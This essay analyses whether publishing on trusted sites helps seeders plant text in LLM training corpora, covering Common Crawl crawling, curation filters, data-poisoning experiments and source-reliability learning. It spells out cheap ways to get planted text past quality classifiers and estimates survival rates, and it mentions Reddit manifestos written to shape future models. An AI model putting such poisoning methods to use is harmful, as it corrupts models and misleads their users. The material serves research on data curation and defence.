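# Publishing on trusted websites to gain influence over AI training data

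## Borrowed reputation in search and in training data

Parasite SEO (search engine optimisation) is the practice of publishing a page on a reputable website so that the site's reputation helps the page rank higher in search results. People mostly do it to sell things. Companies that build language models also gather text from the public web, and they too face far more pages than anyone could read, so a page that benefits from its host site's reputation in search might benefit from it again when a company trains a model.

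In 2024, a guide on the website of Forbes, the business magazine, ranked second on Google for "how to get rid of roaches". The same website ranked second for "best pet insurance" and first for "best cbd gummies". *Forbes Marketplace*, by the search marketer Lofgren, traces this material to a separate company of that name, which ran whole directories of forbes.com and earned its money from advertisements and from commissions when readers bought what the guides recommended. Lofgren estimates that three of those directories received 27.3 million search visits a month, almost twice as many as NerdWallet, a finance site operating since 2009. These figures come from a commercial estimation tool, so they are only rough.

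Forbes had licensed its trademark to the company and held 39.53% of it. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Forbes claimed control through two board seats, but Lofgren doubts that it had control. So people could disagree about how far the roach guide was an outsider's work. If it was, forbes.com is a host, meaning a website or platform that publishes pages other people wrote, as Medium, LinkedIn and Reddit do. The guide is then third-party content, meaning text on a host that someone else wrote or supplied. Host standing is the advantage the guide gets from being on forbes.com, whatever its own merit.

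### Why search engines let a page benefit from its site

Google writes in its guide to its ranking systems that they work at the level of the page but also use signals about the whole site. In a passage that Search Engine Journal quoted, Google adds that good site-wide signals do not make everything on a site rank highly.

A site's record helps in judging a new page, because few other pages link to the new page and few people have clicked on it. The site may have years of links and clicks, and if the same editors choose everything that appears there, their past choices are decent evidence about the next page. This inference fails when an outside firm supplies the page, because the people who earned the site's record had little or no hand in the page.

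According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), the tactic aims to make content rank better than it could on a different site. Google has treated this as spam since March 2024. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its text and links, so that "both our users and our systems think they're dealing with a trusted website". The ranking system and the reader each make a separate mistake, and both mistakes have a counterpart in AI training.

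Publishers agree to such deals because shopping advice makes money. Contributors to The Strategist, New York magazine's own shopping section, told the Columbia Journalism Review that it takes in at least two million dollars a month. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and CNN also have shopping sections. Renting out a directory to a specialist is a quicker way to earn this kind of income.

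### From a web page to training text

A language model learns from a body of text called a training corpus, chiefly by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. A single site usually makes up a tiny share of such a corpus. In 2023 the Washington Post published a tool for looking up sites in C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl. The programmer Willison found that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total.

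A corpus's curators decide which text enters it and in what proportion. They do this with a curation pipeline, a series of mostly automatic steps. Suppose Common Crawl's crawler has fetched the roach guide.

First, an extraction program takes the raw page and keeps the main text, removing menus and other text that isn't part of the article. The advertisement at the top of the guide would probably be lost too. Graf and colleagues found that the text of automatically placed ads never reaches the plain text, because Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts have run. A commission link is not much use in a corpus either, because a model can't click it. The seller can still get the sentence that recommends the product into the corpus.

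Rule-based filters then check the form of documents and discard any that are too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols, in the wrong language or from a blocklisted web address. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of this junk that survived curation from 16.4% to 91.9%.

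Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so if five newspapers' sites ran the same guide, the corpus might keep only one copy. A quality classifier, which is a small model, scores each document by its similarity to examples the curators chose as good, and documents that score below a threshold are dropped. In the last step, mixing, curators decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. Teams order these steps differently, and some skip the classifier.

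Graf and colleagues used reader comments to measure how much third-party content gets through the tools behind Dolma 3. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments with short questions and answers of their own, in stored copies rather than on live sites, and ran the pages through the tools.

| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
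| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each share applies to the pages left after the previous step. Multiplied together with the 3.4%, the shares come to about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The estimate covers a single pipeline and may overstate how many sites would accept an automated comment. A guide in clean professional English ought to do much better than a page with a comment section, but that is a guess.

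### Entry, weight and credence

Of the filters that Graf and colleagues ran, only the address blocklists depend on where a page is hosted. To see what a host's reputation adds, one has to compare how the same guide would fare on forbes.com and on a domain registered last week.

A trusted website might help a page get into the training corpus, because a crawler may be more likely to visit a large, well-linked site and a curator is unlikely to blocklist it.

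The host might also increase a page's weight once the page is in the training corpus. Curators can repeat some sources, so that the model trains on the same page several times, and include only part of others. If they favour sources they think well of, everything on those sources gets more weight, including pages the sources' own staff didn't write.

The model might also give more weight to text from a trusted host, so that a claim under a newspaper's name changes its answers more than the same claim with no name attached. This requires some sign of where the text came from, such as a web address that curators put in front of the document or a name in the text. If extraction removes every trace of Forbes from the roach guide, the model can't give the guide more weight because of Forbes's reputation.

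Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from tarpits and a data-poisoning service in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in the released FineWeb corpus. One page is very little, but it got in without a reputable host, so getting into a corpus is by itself a weak reason to go to the trouble of publishing on a newspaper's site. In search, the roach guide had to outrank every other roach guide, whereas a document in a corpus only has to meet a threshold, which thousands of rivals can also meet. If trusted hosts are worth much to someone who wants to influence a model, the value probably lies in the weight and credence their documents get, or in passing filters stricter than those used for open corpora.

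### Who would do it, and what is on record

A seeder is someone who publishes text to influence models later trained on it. Seeding differs from writing for a chatbot's live web search, where the system fetches pages when a user asks and the text never becomes part of the model. Lawfare treats retrieval and training data as separate layers for this reason, and notes that ChatGPT appears to have abruptly stopped drawing on Reddit more than once. Companies can't as easily switch off text that a model has already learned from, but newly seeded text has no effect until somebody trains the next model on it.

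Selling is the motive with the longest record for publishing on trusted websites. Lofgren reports in *The Billion-Dollar World of Parasite SEO* that the company that worked with Forbes also made deals to run such programmes on the sites of CNN and USA Today. On Reddit, sellers have begun to shift their target from search rankings to chatbots. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* mentions a company, RedRover, that advertises brand placements there, and a forum for "biohackers" that banned all discussion of peptides because sellers' fake posts had overwhelmed it. All these efforts target search, by people or by chatbots, and there is no known case of a seller using a trusted website to influence training data.

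Planting text in training data might work, at least a little. Graf and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without planted text and 63.7% of the time when one token in 100,000 came from planted text. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the gap, leaving 53.6% with planted text and 51.3% without. The effect after tuning shrank as the models grew, and commercial models are vastly larger.

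A well-documented campaign used trusted news sites to spread political claims. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023), in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*, found that articles promoting the Chinese government's positions went out through two press-release services and appeared on at least 32 subdomains of real American news outlets, including the Arizona Republic's finance.azcentral.com. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had hacked the outlets. The subdomains ran on the infrastructure of an outside company, FinancialContent, which possibly supplied the papers with market data, and at least one source said content was published without approval or review. One of the campaign's fake news sites then cited the Arizona Republic subdomain as its source.

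That campaign was aimed at people, few of whom engaged with it. A Russian network seems to be aimed at machines instead. Its sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, infers from this that the network is meant for crawlers, including those that collect training data. The inference is reasonable, but the network publishes on its own sites and so doesn't borrow anyone else's reputation. No political campaign has yet been found that both used trusted sites and demonstrably targeted training data.

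Some people want to damage models without spreading any particular claim. They include the operators of the tarpits and the data-poisoning service that Zhang and colleagues followed, who also run them on their own servers.

The remaining motive is to shape how future models describe AI and themselves. Several people do this openly. Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, reports a corpus of 5,000 novels about a friendly AI, which he posted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. *Make the future non human beings deserve* is a prize contest for hopeful writing about AI systems that protect sentient life, with a plan to offer the best entries directly to AI companies. Both projects draw on "hyperstition", the idea that stories can help bring about what they describe. The idea has experimental support. Researchers who pretrained models of 6.9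 billion parameters found that extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse. Both effects weakened in later training but survived it. However, the researchers controlled the training mix, so it is unclear how much a story posted on the web would do. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on the stories project, describes the result of a first experiment with a related idea as mildly positive, and the more sceptical *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* says only that adding positive stories might be marginally useful. Neither project uses a host site's reputation to disguise its purpose, so people who curate training data can choose whether to include the texts.

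The closest example to a covert case is on Reddit. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post, users who believed they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT began publishing long manifestos, largely in the chatbot's words, about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. One stated purpose of many of these was to get the ideas into the training data of the next generation of models. The post is based on one writer's manual review of hundreds of accounts, and it doesn't give a count of how many stated that aim. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives the same account in partly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

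It is also doubtful that these texts gained much from Reddit's reputation. General forums quickly shut them down, and the people posting them set up their own forums, which were still on Reddit but read mostly by other believers. Nobody has shown that the texts changed a later model, and no similar attempt has come to light on a news site, Medium or LinkedIn.

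## How a site's reputation affects what enters a training corpus

If a host's reputation helps a page enter a training corpus, a copy of the roach guide on forbes.com should do better at some stage of the curation pipeline than an identical copy on a domain registered last week. The crawl is the first stage to check.

### Crawling

Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it can fetch, so it keeps a database of addresses and picks from it each month. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, described the procedure in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from earlier crawls, from a small side crawl just before the main one, and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Common Crawl limits how many of each site's addresses can go into the database, based on the site's harmonic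 centrality.

Harmonic centrality is a measure of how close a site is to all the others when one travels by links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula as

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other site u

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between v and u. A site that is one link away from three others and two links away from four more scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Common Crawl also publishes PageRank, in which each site passes a share of its own score to the sites it links to. Spammers can push up a PageRank score by building groups of sites that link to each other, and Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to game.

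To choose the month's pages, the software gives each address a score. It starts from the page's own ranking, adds a little for every day since the last fetch (more if the page is new), and subtracts a little for every day since the crawler last saw a link to it. It then takes each site's highest-scoring addresses, up to that site's limit. So a new page on forbes.com falls under a higher limit than a page on an unknown domain, but it is chosen only if it scores high enough against the other pages on forbes.com.

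Nagel told Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, that Common Crawl's approach hadn't changed apart from some weights and thresholds, and that a registered domain's rank determines how many of its pages are sampled. The pro-Beijing articles on finance.azcentral.com therefore share the Arizona Republic's allowance, because that subdomain belongs to azcentral.com. Common Crawl can also limit individual subdomains, however.

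Well-ranked sites, such as newspapers, can also announce new pages to the crawler through their sitemaps. In the discussion following *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), Greg Lindahl, who had worked on a search engine's crawler, noted that Nagel follows sitemap links only for "important" domains. The owner of a week-old domain may have to wait for somebody to link to a new page.

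The effect of a site's reputation is easy to overrate, because a site doesn't have to be famous to be included in Common Crawl. According to Common Crawl (2026), the February 2026 crawl took in 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, or about 57 pages per domain on average.

Some of the most famous sites supply relatively few pages to Common Crawl. Reddit.com, medium.com, linkedin.com, forbes.com and cnn.com are all missing from its list of the 500 domains that supplied the most pages to its December 2025 crawl, so each supplied fewer than 78,000 of about 2.2 billion pages. Blogspot.com, where anyone can start a blog for free, supplied 19.4 million. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented" because its crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers shouldn't visit. Common Crawl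 doesn't explain why these particular sites are missing.

A seeder's LinkedIn article may never reach a public crawl, however highly LinkedIn ranks. AI companies can still collect content from such platforms with their own crawlers or under licence, so an article missing from Common Crawl may still be in a commercial model's training data.

### Blocklists and copies

The best public account of the next steps covers Dolma 3, the corpus for the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3. Its curators started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and removed 84.6% of them with rule-based filters. The first filter discards any page whose address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites.

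A sensible curator would not put forbes.com on a blocklist, because that would remove its journalism along with its roach guide. A domain registered last week isn't on the list either, because nobody has heard of it yet, but a trusted host gives protection that lasts. Blocklist maintainers can easily target someone who plants content for years on a few sites of their own, as the Russian propaganda network does, but not someone whose pages are scattered across newspapers and big platforms.

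The remaining rules concern the text itself. One checks for common spam phrases, so sales copy could fail it on any site.

A site's reputation plays almost no role in deduplication. Olmo 3's curators first removed exact copies, which cut about 39 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then kept only the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated long passages, keeping at least one occurrence of each.

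Only one of the two roach guides would survive this. It might well be the Forbes copy, if the crawler visits forbes.com more often and so captured its copy more recently. But both copies contain the same words, so a seeder who wants those words in the corpus doesn't care which one is kept.

Search marketers have lately begun to argue that a high rank in Common Crawl's link data gives a site a larger share of AI training data. Burns (2026), who works at Common Crawl, explains the reasoning in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*: sites with high harmonic centrality get crawled more often, so they appear in more monthly archives, so they make up more of the training data. The crawler does visit these sites more often, but the claim that appearing in more archives increases a site's share of the training data is an inference nobody has measured. It looks wrong for Olmo 3, whose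 curators set out to remove repeated captures of the same page. It could hold for a corpus whose curators deduplicate each monthly crawl separately and then pool the results.

Publishing copies of a document could help it enter a training corpus if curators treated the number of copies as a sign of quality. Olmo 3's curators cite earlier research that found it to be a weak sign, but they gave up that signal when they removed the copies. A curator who used it would favor syndicated text such as the HaiEnergy articles, which went out to at least 32 subdomains of news sites.

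### Quality scores

Selecting training data by PageRank, which treats links to a page as votes for it, lowered model scores in one test. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the test for *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark in which every model is trained with the same recipe and only the data changes. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on web text that had passed only rule-based filters, and 26.1 when trained on just the top fifth of documents by PageRank.

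The 1.4-point gap isn't large, and the researchers say they couldn't properly explore how much scores vary between training runs. Still, this is the most direct test of link-based reputation as a measure of quality, and reputation didn't help.

A simple quality classifier did help, raising the score to 30.2. It was built with a program called fastText and judges a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages used as bad examples. For the good examples they tried several collections, this time testing with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

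| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 dialogues and r/ExplainLikeImFive posts | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, web pages linked from Reddit, and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit alone | 34.7 |

Li and colleagues kept the tenth of the web that most resembled two sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, most of them from conversations with GPT-4. The other was high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people explain things in simple terms. When they kept a fifth of the web instead, the score fell from 41.0 to 38.7.

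Text from one platform therefore helps define quality for the whole web. Pages are still scored on their text rather than their host, so a page on reddit.com gets no bonus over one on an unknown blog that reads just as much like a patient answer to a simple question. A seeder might try to shift the standard by getting posts voted up in r/ExplainLikeImFive, but each post would be one of some 200,000 good examples. It would be much easier to have a chatbot write the roach guide, since a chatbot's prose probably already resembles the GPT-4 dialogues.

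FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filtered corpus, was built using a classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its developers had a large language model grade a sample of pages, then trained a small model to imitate the grades. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how far these scores depend on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose even more.

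These averages are far below 3, the usual threshold, so most rewritten pages would still fail. About 6% of the rewritten pages (about 7% according to the abstract) passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold after scoring 2 or less in their original form. Part of the problem seems to come from the language model that did the original grading. Three people graded each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers chose those pages from the ones where rewriting made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

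A seeder can do this kind of rewriting for a few cents, and it works on any site. Changing a text's style is a cheaper way to pass a filter like FineWeb-Edu's than getting the text onto a newspaper's website.

News sites may even be at a disadvantage. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats and examined which of them quality filters favour. The mixture of pages that FineWeb-Edu favours resembled the one that best prepares a model for MMLU, a test of exam-style questions. The MMLU mixture has extra pages on science and technology, history and health, and extra academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Copying only the filter's mixture of topics and formats, without its scores for individual pages, kept up to 84% of its benefit. So a good part of the filter's effect comes from favouring some kinds of page over others.

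Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier strongly favours certain subjects. Straight news reporting isn't among the favoured kinds, but this is indirect evidence, and they draw no conclusion about news. The DataComp-LM classifier favours different text. In tests for *SmolLM2* (2025), a small language model, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on educational benchmarks, while models trained on DataComp-LM's corpus, which has more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. Neither classifier's set of good examples looks much like a report from a city council meeting, and a how-to guide is closer to both. A third-party guide on a news site may therefore outscore the site's own journalism.

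### Fixed shares for named sources

Curators used to weigh reputation more directly. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI gathered text from five sources and set each one's share of the training mix. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60%. Another 22% came from WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Two book collections supplied 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%.

These shares differ considerably from the sizes of the sources. Burns repeats a claim that over 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, but that is Common Crawl's share of the text OpenAI had collected. During training, OpenAI used less than half of the Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia about three times. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore had roughly seven times the weight of the same sentence on an ordinary web page.

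Meta did something similar for its first Llama model. Wikipedia, books, arXiv (a repository of scientific papers), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer network) made up 18% of the training mixture, and the rest was filtered web text. Outsiders can write on most of the named sources, but they don't include any newspapers, Medium or LinkedIn. A seeder who had paid to publish on a news site would therefore have gained nothing from the 18%.

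The case for reserving a share of training data for named sources has weakened as filters have improved. Li and colleagues compared models trained only on Common Crawl text with models that got a third of their data from the same named sources as Llama, a larger share than Llama used. Adding these sources raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text was C4, an older and less strictly filtered corpus, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text had been filtered with the new classifier. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3, a small fraction of Wikipedia's share in GPT-3.

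### The Olmo 3 pipeline

Olmo 3's curators still favour some pages heavily, but they choose them by topic and style. After deduplication they had 9.7 billion web documents. One classifier assigned each document to one of 24 topics defined by Wettig and colleagues. A second classifier, based on DataComp-LM's but with more chatbot conversations among its examples of good text, scored each document's quality. The curators then split each topic into 20 equal tiers by score, giving 480 groups.

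To choose how much of each topic to use, the researchers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best one. The predicted mixture had much more science and software than the web does. They then decided how often to repeat each tier within each topic, up to seven times. In one example, they dropped the bottom 40% of a topic and included the top 5% seven times.

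The roach guide would presumably go under home and hobbies and compete only with other pages there. If it reads more like a chatbot's answer than 95% of them do, the model could see it seven times. Wikipedia had about the same advantage in GPT-3, but the guide can get it on any site. Wettig and colleagues explain that curators don't group pages by web domain because there would be far too many groups to manage. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, they found 14.7 million domains with no more than a thousand documents each.

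The host does play some part in Olmo 3 outside this main procedure. The mixture includes Wikipedia and GitHub as separate sources, along with academic PDFs from a crawl focused on academic sites. The web address may also slightly influence a page's topic label. Wettig and colleagues designed their topics for a classifier that uses a page's address as well as its text. Olmo 3's curators replaced that classifier with a faster model that imitates it. If the new model also takes the address as input, a forbes.com page could get a different topic, and so a different quota, from a page with the same text on another site.

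Reddit is the clearest example. Late in training, Olmo 3's developers used another 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully than the earlier data. Of these, 5.9% were multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from posts and comments in academic subreddits. This gave a claim in one of those comments a second way into the model, which it wouldn't have had on an ordinary website. However, the developers picked particular subreddits, so the reputation of those subreddits mattered more than that of Reddit as a whole.

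### Comments on other people's pages

For the chance that an outsider's text gets through all of this, the best available figure is still the estimate by Graf and colleagues for reader comments. They call their method HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues put the first at 3.4%, from their scan of 181,857 pages, the second at 71.9%, and the third, which combines the three filtering steps in the earlier table, at 5.5%. The product is 0.13%. They write 0.15% in their introduction without explaining the difference, but it matters little because the inputs are less precise than that.

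The 3.4% figure is the least certain input. It counts pages that show signs of a comment section, and many of those don't let everyone comment. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, or 23%, accept comments without an account. But 372,883 is about twice the number of pages in the main scan, so the two counts can't describe the same sample. If the 23% is nevertheless right, someone without an account could comment on only about 0.8% of pages.

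The 0.13% figure overstates the difficulty for a seeder because it is the chance for a random page. Most random pages have no comment section, and a seeder can skip those. For a page that accepts comments, the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as a possible target, a number from earlier work on planting hidden triggers in models. To reach it at 0.13%, a seeder would have to try about 190,000 pages, but would post comments on only about 6,300 of them.

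A comment's claims have little effect on whether it passes the filters. In one test, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed with a quality score of about 0.003, far above the threshold of about 0.00001 for its topic. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this didn't significantly improve the odds of survival. That makes sense if the score depends mostly on the rest of the page, which other people wrote, since the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words.

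Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted text, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of cases, but strings of random characters, which an attacker might use to make a model produce gibberish, survived in only 1.2%.

Automatically placed advertisements don't get this far. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, and nearly 93% of the slots were empty. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which runs a page's scripts. Most of the advertisements then appeared, but usually inside frames that the extraction software can't read. The readable text was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

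They left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that publishers place themselves, because publishers control those. So the result doesn't cover the roach guide or any other article that a company pays to have published. Such an article looks like any other to a text extractor.

### When the outsider controls the whole page

A seeder who publishes an article on a host faces different odds from one who leaves a comment. The table compares the HalfLife figures with rough guesses for an article.

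| Step | Comment on someone else's page | Whole article on a host |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 3.4% of pages have a comment section | Depends on the host's rules or price |
| Crawling | Not estimated, because the pages came from a finished crawl | Depends on the host's allowance and robots.txt |
| Extraction | 71.9% | Probably close to 100% |
| Filtering | 5.5% | Perhaps 47% |

The 47% is the share of comment pages that passed the quality classifier after passing the other filters. Applying it to a competent English article assumes that the article passes all the rule-based and language filters, which is plausible because the writer can run the public versions before publishing. On that assumption, an article that Common Crawl has already fetched is about twelve times as likely to enter the corpus as a comment on a page that takes comments.

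The real advantage might be bigger or smaller, since a polished guide would score differently from an obvious sales pitch. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently from Dolma 3's curators. Nobody has tested this by publishing articles on real websites and checking which ones ended up in a corpus.

This improvement comes almost entirely from control over the text rather than the host's reputation, and a seeder with a free blog has the same control. Reputation matters mainly in the crawling row, where it can help or hurt the seeder. A new article in a newspaper that ranks well and admits crawlers has a good chance of being fetched. If the host blocks Common Crawl, Common Crawl won't fetch the article, and a free blog would be the better choice for a corpus built only from recent public crawls.

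## Whether models learn more from text that carries a trusted source's name

The seeder hopes that when someone asks a model trained on the roach guide how to get rid of roaches, the model will recommend the guide's product more readily because the guide came from forbes.com. This can happen only if some sign of forbes.com survives in the training text and the model has learned to make more use of text with that sign. Experiments on artificial data show that models can learn this, but it is much less certain that they do so with ordinary web pages, most of which reach the model without any label naming the site.

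### Reliable and unreliable tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, by training it further on a small specialised dataset about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might appear in the questions only as "xyz".

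The first stage of fine-tuning used definitions and questions with answers. A definition linked a string to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the string and "qwerty" is a tag of six random characters that stands in for a source. An answer might say that xyz was a queen. One tag always introduced correct definitions, so the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Another tag always introduced false ones, so if a definition said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about abc fitted someone else. Each tag covered 1,000 people. The definitions and the questions were separate documents, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting them.

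In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, which used new strings and new people, with 320 for each tag. Nothing in this stage showed which definitions were right, so the model couldn't improve its training score by favouring one tag. It then answered questions about the new people, and did better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

The differences, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call "small but significant", held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The gap appeared only when it had to use the definitions to answer other questions, which is also what a seeder needs a model to do. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text without anyone designing it to.

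They also tried a tag the model had never seen, and one result doesn't fit well with the idea that a good reputation helps. When they asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on people defined with the new tag than on people defined with the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead. But in the two-stage version of that test, the model had learned to discount a bad source and gave no bonus to a good one. If web pages worked the same way, being on forbes.com would help the roach guide only in comparison with a site the model had learned to ignore, and a domain registered last week would do just as well as forbes.com.

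The results of another variation are more favorable to the seeder. Because real sources are sometimes wrong, the researchers varied how often the definitions under each tag were true. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike, and it treated them more differently as the tags became more informative. When the better tag was right for 95% of people and the worse one for 5%, the model made more use of the better tag's false definitions than of the worse tag's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. A newspaper site with a few paid guides among thousands of honest articles closely resembles the 95% tag.

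The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only weakly in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. It weakened when the model processed more examples per training step, though performance in general also fell. On the direct questions, the tags made a difference only when the person's name came last in the definition, so a seeder's phrasing could matter as much as the site.

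One explanation concerns the direction in which text pushes the model. Each piece of training text suggests a small change to the parameters, and the direction of that change comes from its gradient. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient of a definition, d, with the gradient of a question about the same person, q:

similarity = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Learning such a definition therefore also moved the model towards answering the questions correctly. It is unclear why the first stage has this effect.

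The researchers also checked whether the model looked up the source when it answered. They trained a simple classifier to guess, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the string. With the standard word order, the classifier did no better than chance, so the tag probably has its effect while the model is learning.

### Two invented news outlets

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used sources that look more like newspapers. They invented 60 chatbots and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which the training data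 contained only the outlets' conflicting descriptions.

| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When an outlet was right three times out of four, the model gave that outlet's answer nearly every time. When the outlets were equally reliable, the score was 60% rather than the 50% expected by chance, which suggests how noisy these figures are. The model only had to recall a description in these tests. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave as the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive.

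In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. The model has no other evidence of reliability, such as the fact that Forbes employs fact-checkers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could therefore support each other enough to look reliable. A seeder's own little-known domain could also come to count as reliable if it published accurate, unremarkable pages for a few years and the training data showed which pages came from it.

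### A marker on useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model could store by training models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. When the models were trained on each person 100 times and on nothing else, they could store at least one bit of knowledge per parameter.

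Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk biographies, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. These described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in training. The models still saw each useful biography 100 times, but their capacity for the useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special marker at the start of every useful document, capacity fell only by a factor of two. When the models saw each useful biography 300 times, capacity fell by a factor of three without the marker and did not fall with it.

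The models learned to prioritize text that followed the marker without being told what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. They report that marking the junk text also works, which may be useful to a curator who would rather label a suspect section than delete it.

The factor of 20 may not carry over to seeded claims. Text in the experiment counted as useful because its facts were repeated, and every marked fact appeared 100 times. The roach guide's claim about a product may appear only once. The experiment doesn't show that a model learns such a claim better when it follows a marker that usually introduces useful facts.

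### Putting the web address in front

Metadata conditioning applies this idea to real web text by putting a document's source in front of it during training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with "URL:" and its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, followed by a blank line and the text. The model was trained to predict only the text, using the domain as a clue.

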